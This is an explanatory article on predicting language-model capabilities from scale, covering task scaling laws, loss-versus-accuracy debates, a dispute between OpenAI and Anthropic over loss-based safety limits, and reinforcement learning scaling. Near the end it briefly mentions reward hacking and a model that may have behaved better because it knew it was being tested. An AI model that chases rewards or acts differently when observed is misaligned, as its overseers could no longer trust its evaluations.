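A common method predicts the loss on the test's answers from the training recipe, then predicts accuracy from that loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to forecast the scores of two open models, the versions of OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained 16 small models with the same architecture and mix of text. These had between 190 million and 1.3 billion weights and were trained on between 20 and 200 tokens per weight. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the computing power used for the two targets.

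The intermediate loss, called the task loss, is the surprisal of the correct answer given the question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. In one question, a woman is trying to bathe a dog, and the correct answer is that she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". The team computes the same quantity for the wrong answers and counts whichever answer has the lowest loss as the model's choice.

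The first step is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, applied to the task loss and with new constants for every test. The second step is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, which can be written as

accuracy = g + h / (1 + exp(k(L − m)))

Here L is the task loss, g is the accuracy of a model with no skill at the task, g + h is the highest possible accuracy, m is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between those two values, and k sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints of the small models, plus an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy.

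Suppose a test has four options, with g = 0.25, h = 0.75, k = 6 and m = 0.8. To keep the first step simple, suppose the task loss is 0.5 + 0.8 × C^−0.15, where C is computing power as a multiple of the smallest model's. Then:

| Computing power | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 28.6% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 37.6% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 64.3% |

A straight line through the first two accuracies would give about 56% for the largest model. The sigmoid does better because it lets accuracy rise faster in the middle of the range, but errors in the predicted loss also have a larger effect there. If the first step overestimates the loss by 0.04, the forecast is 4.5 points too low for the largest model but only 0.7 points too low for the smallest.

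The two OLMo models used about 80 and 200 times as much computing power as the largest small model. The forecasts for both were within 2 points on four tests, including MMLU, and the average error over all eight tests was about 4 points. The largest errors were on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the forecasts were about 17% too low.

Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a small model. The sigmoid tended to miss by more on tests where the loss fluctuated more (the correlation was 0.82). A developer can measure this fluctuation before training the large model. But the team left two noisy tests out of the main eight, so the average error of 4 points describes tests with fairly little noise. BoolQ, one of the two, also shows that a forecast can be accurate by luck. The first step missed the loss by 11.4% and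 the second, given the true loss, missed accuracy by 4.3%, yet the two steps together missed accuracy by only 1.8%.

The best loss to use as the intermediate step varies from test to test. Replacing the task loss with the loss on general web text cut the prediction error for the 7-billion-weight model on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised it for the larger model on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%. Although questions that list options and ask for a letter better reflect the abilities of large models, the team mostly avoided them because models with fewer than several billion weights tend to score at chance on them.

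### Straight from computing power to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues leave out the middle step. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. If Q is the rescaled accuracy and C is the computing power, their law is

−ln Q = A/C^α

with A and α fitted separately for each test. For example, suppose a model scores 40% on a test with four options, and one with ten times the computing power scores 55%. The rescaled scores are 0.2 and 0.4, and their negative logarithms are 1.61 and 0.92. Ten times the computing power has multiplied the logarithm by 0.57, so another factor of ten should bring it to 0.52, which is a rescaled score of 0.59 and an ordinary score of about 70%.

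The team ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion weights. They fitted the law to the runs that used less computing power and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points.

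This basic law assumes a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per weight. To cover other ratios, the team replaced A/C^α with one term for the number of weights and another for the amount of data. The average error on unseen runs was 1.8 points. They also fitted a formula for programming tests that allow a model several attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt works. Extra attempts helped more when the model had more training. The error was 2.8 points when they extended this formula to larger models or to more than 32 attempts.

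On the same data, Krajewski and colleagues compared the direct law with two versions of the two-step method. The direct law missed by 1.5 points, and the two-step versions missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They think errors in the first step grow in the second. Bhagia and colleagues had found the reverse, with their one-step fit missing by more than 30 points. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Krajewski's group rescaled the scores, left out runs within 5 points of chance and extrapolated less than tenfold, while Bhagia's group extrapolated about a hundredfold. Neither result shows which method would do better over a thousandfold increase.

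Leaving out the runs near chance makes the fit more stable, but the law then can't forecast when an ability will first appear. It applies only once scores on a test have started to improve with scale, and that point differs between tests. It also applies only to one mix of training text. When the team trained models on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the law still fitted eight general tests, but the models scored close to chance on mathematics and programming.

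### Why the wrong options matter

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options, which the task loss leaves out. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct one of four options. The model is right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, so that each wrong option gets 0.2, but wrong if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

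A model can get worse at a multiple-choice question as its loss on the correct answer falls. Suppose a small model gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong one 0.01, and a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but the larger model picks the wrong one. This can happen easily because wrong options are usually plausible text, and a model that predicts text better also gives them higher probability.

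Schaeffer and colleagues followed individual questions through each step of scoring in five families of models to find where predictability is lost. They started with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On ARC-Challenge, this quantity had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the available options. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did little to restore them because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

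These effects don't cancel out over a large test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer, which depends on the question. The team suggests forecasting the probability of every option for every question. This may be possible, since larger models tend to raise the probabilities of the correct and wrong options together, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

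Bhagia's group had tried a simpler version of this idea, a task loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It improved some forecasts, but on MMLU it raised the prediction error for the larger model from 0.7% to 20.2%. In a two-step forecast, an intermediate quantity that determines accuracy more closely is useful only if it can itself be predicted.

### Forecasts from public models

Few organisations can afford to train a series of models just to fit a curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) instead uses about 100 models that other developers had already published. These models were built too differently for a single curve to relate score to computing power, so the method describes each model by a few underlying capability measures, which account for most of the variation in scores on standard tests. Families of models differ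 in how efficiently they turn computing power into these capabilities, but the capabilities relate to performance in the same way in every family.

A forecaster can then plot a new task against capability instead of computing power. Ruan found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth sigmoid on this scale and were predictable from smaller models. The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) from its scores on simpler, non-agent tests. Because this forecast relied on GPT-4's own scores, it predicted how an existing model would do on a new task. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster would also have to know how efficiently its family turns computing power into capability, which is difficult for a new training recipe.

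Another approach is to forecast the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of computing power. For *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results for about 5,000 public models and tested some 2,000 more. Most had received further training after pretraining, for instance to follow instructions. For each of six tests, they fitted a sigmoid curve meant to lie at or above the scores of 98% of models. At 10^24 operations of pretraining, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

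They fitted the curves to models from one period, then counted how many models from the next period stayed below them. On four of the six tests, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models exceeded the curve more often than intended because developers were getting better results from the same amount of pretraining. These checks looked only about three months ahead and only at amounts of computing power that earlier models had already reached. They test whether a curve stays valid as training methods change, not whether it extends to larger models.

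Accounting for computing power also improved the predictions less than the smooth curves suggest. Over all six tests, the share of models below the sigmoid differed from the intended share by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power. A curve drawn through the top 2% of results is a poor guide to what a particular project will achieve. Its advantage is that it rises steadily with computing power, whereas larger models straight from pretraining often scored lower than smaller ones.

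### When the small models can't do the task

If every small model scores at chance, there is no trend in accuracy to extend to larger models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) therefore fine-tuned the small models, which means they trained them further on examples of the task. This makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They varied the number of examples, fitted a curve to how far the point where the ability appears shifted, and used the curve to estimate where that point would be without fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. This is a short range, and the method needs a set of solved examples, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

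*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* avoids the extra training. The method gives a model the text of a worked solution and records the probabilities the model assigns at each step. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the earlier ones. The paper combines ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 proxy metrics from one pass over the solution. One measure, for example, is whether the solution's next token was among the model's top five predictions. The solutions in the main experiment came from three strong open models, and some had wrong answers.

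That experiment ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard tests in mathematics, science and programming. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than chance. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave a correlation of 0.36. A single proxy metric reached 0.54, and a weighted combination reached 0.81 on tests that were not used to choose the weights. Choosing the weights did require known scores for some of the models on other tests.

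The paper also predicted accuracy itself, not just a ranking, by extrapolating from earlier in a training run. Its error was about half that of the alternatives when extrapolating over an 18-fold increase in computing power. In a third experiment, tiny models helped to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a model with a billion weights would do after training on each. The rankings were as good as those from testing the small models directly, and took about a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

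However, following a solution is easier than writing one. In the proxy test, the model reads an expert's earlier steps, which are probably correct, while a model working alone has to build on its own steps, including any mistakes. Two models with the same proxy score could therefore perform quite differently on long problems, where small errors compound.

### How often scores follow a predictable curve

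Most of the results so far come from tests that researchers chose partly because small models made visible progress on them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed as loss on ordinary text fell. On only 18 of them (39%), scores stayed close to a smooth curve that a simple formula could extend. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

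Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another web collection, RedPajama. They plotted the same test scores against loss on C4 and then against loss on computer code. On HellaSwag, both groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss when it was measured on code. On CoQA, which asks questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

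Results also depend on the experimental setup. A second study included ten of the same tasks, and three of them behaved differently there. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the models more answer options. BoolQ scores showed a trend only in the first study, apparently because the second study's models were too similar in loss for a trend to be visible.

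The 39% figure depends on which models and tasks were tested, so it should not be read as the share of all abilities that are predictable. As the BoolQ example shows, a wider range of models might have turned some of the irregular tasks into regular ones. Poorly trained small models may also have caused some of the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that tiny models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The scaling law for loss had not fully appeared with 16 combinations of settings at each size, but it was accurate with 256. Long extrapolations were still unreliable after careful tuning. Separate fits to 128 runs per size agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the loss an infinitely large model would have.

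Three of the same researchers then helped build a predictor that assumes no formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 9,504 curves of accuracy over training, taken from 144 runs of open models. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the new model gives to 256,000 individual words of text, and predicts a range for each later score.

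The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for sigmoids fitted to average loss, even though only the sigmoids received the true future loss. About 78% of the actual scores fell inside ranges meant to contain 80% of them. The network also worked on model families it had not been trained on, including models with up to 12 billion weights, although the largest model in its training data had 1 billion. The sigmoids' errors were around four times as large on those families as on familiar ones.

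Hu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to using individual probabilities, since averaging them into one loss made the forecasts worse. But the method can forecast only after a fifth of the training run, and only up to about five times the computing power used by that point. A developer could therefore use it to decide whether to stop a run, but not whether to start one. The network also learned from existing models, so it has no obvious way to predict a type of curve that none of them showed.

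### Does equal loss mean equal capability?

The two-step method and many comparisons between architectures depend on the idea that models with the same loss can do the same things. *Small-Scale Experiments* makes a strong version of this claim, that capability depends only on pretraining loss when the pretraining data is held fixed. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* seems to refute this by describing models with equal loss but clearly different abilities.

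The strong claim relies on Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and plotted each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to standard tests. Models that shared a collection of training text fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size, learning rate or length of input. Changing the architecture made little difference either. The team compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. A change of training text, by contrast, moved the whole curve. Four of their models, each with about 420 million weights and 8 billion training tokens, illustrate this:

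| Architecture | Training text | Loss on that kind of text | Average loss on five kinds of text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on text, but their losses on the test answers differ by 0.74. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, which presumably resemble exam questions more closely. The differences between architectures trained on the same text are 0.16 and 0.03.

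These figures are all losses, and a model's loss on test answers can fall without its accuracy improving. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, for example, fell along a smooth curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* also checks accuracy directly on a few easy tests. Two versions of the transformer with normalisation steps in different places followed the same trend of accuracy against loss, but the models compared had at most 134 million weights.

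The contrary evidence comes from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text. They had generated the text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and they continued training until the models had almost reached it. They then measured ability by training a new classifier on the models' internal activity, for instance to identify the grammatical role of part of a sentence.

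In three situations, ability varied even though loss was nearly constant. Ability kept improving when training continued after the loss had levelled off. It was 2 to 7 points higher in larger models, depending on the dataset. It was lower in a network that the team had trained to be hard to adapt. That network had a loss of 3.206 and scored 83.1% on one task, whereas an ordinary network with the same architecture had a loss of 3.204 and scored 89.9%. A table of the correct probabilities, which had the best possible loss of 3.196, scored 71.2%.

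Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Text is never fully predictable, so each batch of examples keeps changing the weights even when the loss can't fall further. The team proved, under simplifying assumptions, that these changes gradually move a network towards flatter solutions with the same loss. Among their trained networks, those with flatter solutions did better on the new tasks. A larger network has more possible solutions, including flatter ones.

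Fixing the training data can't settle the disagreement, because Liu's group also compared models trained on the same data. But the two groups measured different things. Mayilvahanan's group took answers from a model's ordinary output probabilities. If two models give exactly the right probabilities for every text of the kind they trained on, they must get the same result on any test that scores those probabilities on that kind of text. Liu's group found differences in internal activity, which show up when someone trains a new classifier on that activity or fine-tunes the whole network. Two models could give identical outputs and still differ in how quickly they learn a new task.

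The two groups also studied different conditions. Liu's effect was clearest close to the lowest possible loss, which models trained on real text are not known to reach. Far from that limit, changing a model's size or architecture mostly moves it along the same curve, and the remaining differences of a few points are easy to miss in a plot that covers a wide range of losses. Mayilvahanan's group varied common training settings and did not try to produce a model that had the same loss as the others but performed worse.

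This reconciles most of the evidence, but the strong claim is still overstated. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models learned better from examples in their input than smaller models of similar perplexity, even though no new classifier was trained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention a training method that adds layers gradually and changes the relationship between loss and accuracy. They also suspect that using the same weights to read and output tokens may shift their curves. Equal loss is better evidence of roughly equal ability when models share their training text, use conventional recipes and are tested without further training. Public models seldom share their training text, and reinforcement learning after pretraining further weakens the connection between loss and ability.

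The rough correspondence between loss and abilities is often enough for a developer choosing between two architectures. If both train on the same text, the one that reaches a given loss with less compute will probably also reach the corresponding abilities with less compute, whatever those turn out to be. The correspondence is less useful for forecasting a model with a lower loss than any earlier one, because the forecaster has no model of equal loss to compare it with and has to extend a curve again.

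## Reinforcement learning and the gap between pretraining loss and capability

Most of the forecasts described so far are for models that have only been pretrained. Commercial models then go through reinforcement learning, which can greatly raise their test scores without changing their reported loss. In late 2026, this gap between loss and capability led to a public disagreement between OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, over how much pretraining loss reveals about a model's intelligence.

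### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Much reinforcement learning uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model attempts each task several times, usually writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before it answers. The checker then gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the simplest version, the training program changes the weights after each attempt by the rule

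θ ← θ + η(r − b)∇ log P(attempt)

where θ and η are the weights and the step size, as before, r is the reward, b is the average reward of the model's attempts at that task, and P(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote. Attempts that do better than average become more likely, and attempts that do worse become less likely. If every attempt fails, r equals b each time and the model learns nothing from the task.

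Suppose a model knows two ways of solving a kind of problem. It uses a careful method 10% of the time, which works in 80% of cases, and a quick method 90% of the time, which works in 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each round of training keeps only the successful attempts and adjusts the model until it uses the methods in the same proportions as those attempts did. Every round then multiplies the odds of the careful method by four:

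| Rounds of training | Use of the careful method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% |

The model solves three times as many problems although neither method has improved.

Developers measure pretraining loss before any of this happens, so it can't reflect the gain. Measuring the loss again afterwards wouldn't help. Suppose the pretraining texts also used the careful method 10% of the time. The pretrained model then predicts the choice of method as well as anyone could, with an average surprisal of 0.33 nats. After four rounds, the model is much better at solving problems, but it gives the careful method a probability close to 1, so its average surprisal on the same texts rises to 3.05 nats.

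Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) lets the model apply it. Raschka is still fascinated by how well loss tracks the performance users perceive.

### Pachocki's case for loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use loss as a shared metric. He proposed that they agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI measured all the models on the same data, which Cotra and Denain describe as a fixed set from its own codebase that the models had not trained on.

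The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists his reasons in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number. It doesn't reach a maximum, as ordinary tests do when models get nearly everything right. It can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

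杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports which abilities Pachocki associates with each level of loss:

| Loss | Models | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | GPT-6 and later | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Recent models | Solving one open mathematical problem after another |
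| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | New abilities that nobody can yet name or test |

The fourth row describes the experience of OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) reports that researchers watched on the company's messaging system as models solved problems the researchers had thought about for years, without training aimed at those problems. This is good evidence that general improvements in a model can produce striking abilities.

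It is weaker evidence that loss can predict the abilities. Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after seeing both, which supports Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted them. The last row of the table is a forecast, but it doesn't specify any ability. The models with losses near 0.76 also came after several years of improvement in reinforcement learning, so their mathematical results can't be credited to lower loss alone.

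According to 杨, Pachocki concedes that developers measure loss on different data, that loss has no direct connection to practical tasks, and that a chain of thought can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given body of text, and Pachocki thinks small improvements near that floor could bring large gains in intelligence. The same drop in loss, from 0.76 to 0.70, would remove 13% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.3, but 38% if it were 0.6.

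There are doubts about the measurements too. In his newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

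Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

His evidence compares loss with a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, devised by the research group Epoch AI. 机器之心 gives these figures:

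| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measured loss on its own code, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's. 机器之心 adds that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which makes the two companies' index scores only roughly comparable.

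Among OpenAI's models, the index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz similarly observes in Don't Worry About the Vase that OpenAI's losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time must have come from later stages of training, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

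However, the table also supports Pachocki to some extent. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long reasoning training that distinguishes o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. Loss seems to be a fair guide to capability when models have had similar training after pretraining.

Anthropic's recent models show the same tendency. 机器之心 reports loss and index for seven of them, from Fable 5, released in June 2026, to an unreleased model from November. In order of falling loss, their index scores are 169.9, 174.6, 177.4, 175.8, 179.4, 181.8 and 186.3, with only one pair out of order. The models with lower loss are also mostly newer, so better reinforcement learning may have contributed to this rise.

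Even so, the rise in the capability index for a given fall in loss varies. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, the index rose by about 10 points for every 0.01 that the loss fell. Between Fable 5 and the November model, it rose by between 6 and 7 points. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, but the capability index has not accelerated by the same amount.

Even without any reinforcement learning, a less accurate model can have the lower loss, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two possible words. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.59. The other is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, so each mistake adds heavily to its loss, which averages 0.70. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses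 this effect in general. A more confident model has the lower loss only if its accuracy has risen enough to match its confidence.

### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's next objection is that a developer could get around a limit by making its loss look worse than necessary. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could add a second training objective, or train the model to do something other than predict the next token. They could also leave a mismatch between the formats of the training text and the test data. Doing any of these does not have to weaken the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Developers could also move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, after they have measured the loss.

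Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model.

A developer could make its model's pretraining loss worse and lose almost no revenue, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Making the model look worse on a capability index would be harder, because the developer would have to release a weaker product or lie about its results. The ease of manipulating loss is a serious problem if rival companies have to trust a limit based on it. It matters much less for a company's internal forecasts, since the company has no reason to mislead itself. However, an honest change of training method can also disturb a loss trend.

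Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In an automated audit of four Claude models, those built on stronger pretrained models misbehaved less, scoring from 3.19 for the smallest down to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary. The largest model was the most aware that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

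### How fast abilities improve at a fixed loss

The comparisons between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are striking but few. Ivanov estimated the average effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion weights. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text written after all of them had been trained, corrected for differences in how they split text into tokens, and fitted the formula

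index = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly rise in the index among models with the same loss, was estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about half of their progress would have continued with no improvement in loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts, which makes Ord's worry about OpenAI's use of code somewhat less pressing.

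A forecaster who knew the exact loss of next year's model would still need to add several points for improvements after pretraining. The release date is a proxy for all of these, including better reinforcement learning, better training data for that stage and longer reasoning at the time of use. Forecasters should not treat 6.9 points a year as a constant. The three Claude Sonnet models in the earlier table gained 10.5 points in the eight months to February 2025, or nearly 16 points a year, though on Anthropic's version of the index. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came when developers first trained models to reason at length. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit on loss led companies to put more effort into later training.

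### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

If loss can't register the effects of reinforcement learning, a forecaster needs a scaling law for that stage as well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised chip). They fitted the S-shaped curve

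R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and R is the average share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the computing power at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A power law like the one for loss would be a poor choice because a success rate can't go above 100%.

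In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Repeated runs suggested an uncertainty of about two percentage points in the ceiling. These forecasts are good, but they extend only to two or three times the computation used for the fit, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results from models trained with a thousandth of its computation.

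The shape of the curve explains much of the difficulty. When C is far below M, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C/M)^B, and a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives almost the same results as a low ceiling with an early one. Take two runs that both start at 30% with B = 1:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 4,000 | Ceiling 90%, midpoint 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33.3% | 33.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.0% | 36.7% |
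| 16,000 | 54.0% | 70.0% |
| 64,000 | 58.2% | 83.3% |

Nobody could tell these runs apart after 1,000 GPU-hours with ordinary noise in the scores. A forecaster has to wait until the curve begins to bend, and by then the run has used a substantial part of its compute budget.

The recipe can also change the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that most choices, such as how to normalise the rewards or order the problems, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. But using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. A forecast made with one recipe is therefore no guide to what a competitor's recipe will achieve, and a developer who compares two recipes on short runs may choose the worse one.

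Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied model size instead in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models from one family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on mathematics problems. The error rate followed a power law in computing power and in data. Larger models learned more efficiently, though this advantage appeared to level off.

Both laws describe success on the kind of problem the model is trained on. A developer could use them to estimate how many more olympiad problems a model will solve after another month of training on olympiad problems. They don't cover abilities that no training task exercises, or tasks the model has never solved.

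### Does reinforcement learning find new algorithms?

In the example with two methods, training could only change how often the model used each one. A method that the model never tried would never have spread, because multiplying zero by four gives zero. If real reinforcement learning works like this, it increases the use of algorithms that pretraining has already built, and a forecaster could look for them in the pretrained model.

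Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

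Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 1%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model almost always solves both, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their pretrained versions overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The pretrained models also already gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve.

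Lucky guesses could explain some of the correct answers. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning on hard problems and found valid solutions to most of them, so guessing doesn't explain the whole result. A more important limitation is that they studied open models from early 2025, whose reinforcement learning was brief by current standards.

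Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They designed families of programming puzzles, including some that a pretrained model never solved in a large number of attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions would have taught the model nothing, because every attempt would have earned zero. They therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later rewarded only programs that passed them all. After a long period with almost no complete solutions, the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

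The trained models could also solve new puzzles from the same family and puzzles that combined skills they had practised separately. They did poorly when a puzzle required an entirely different kind of solution.

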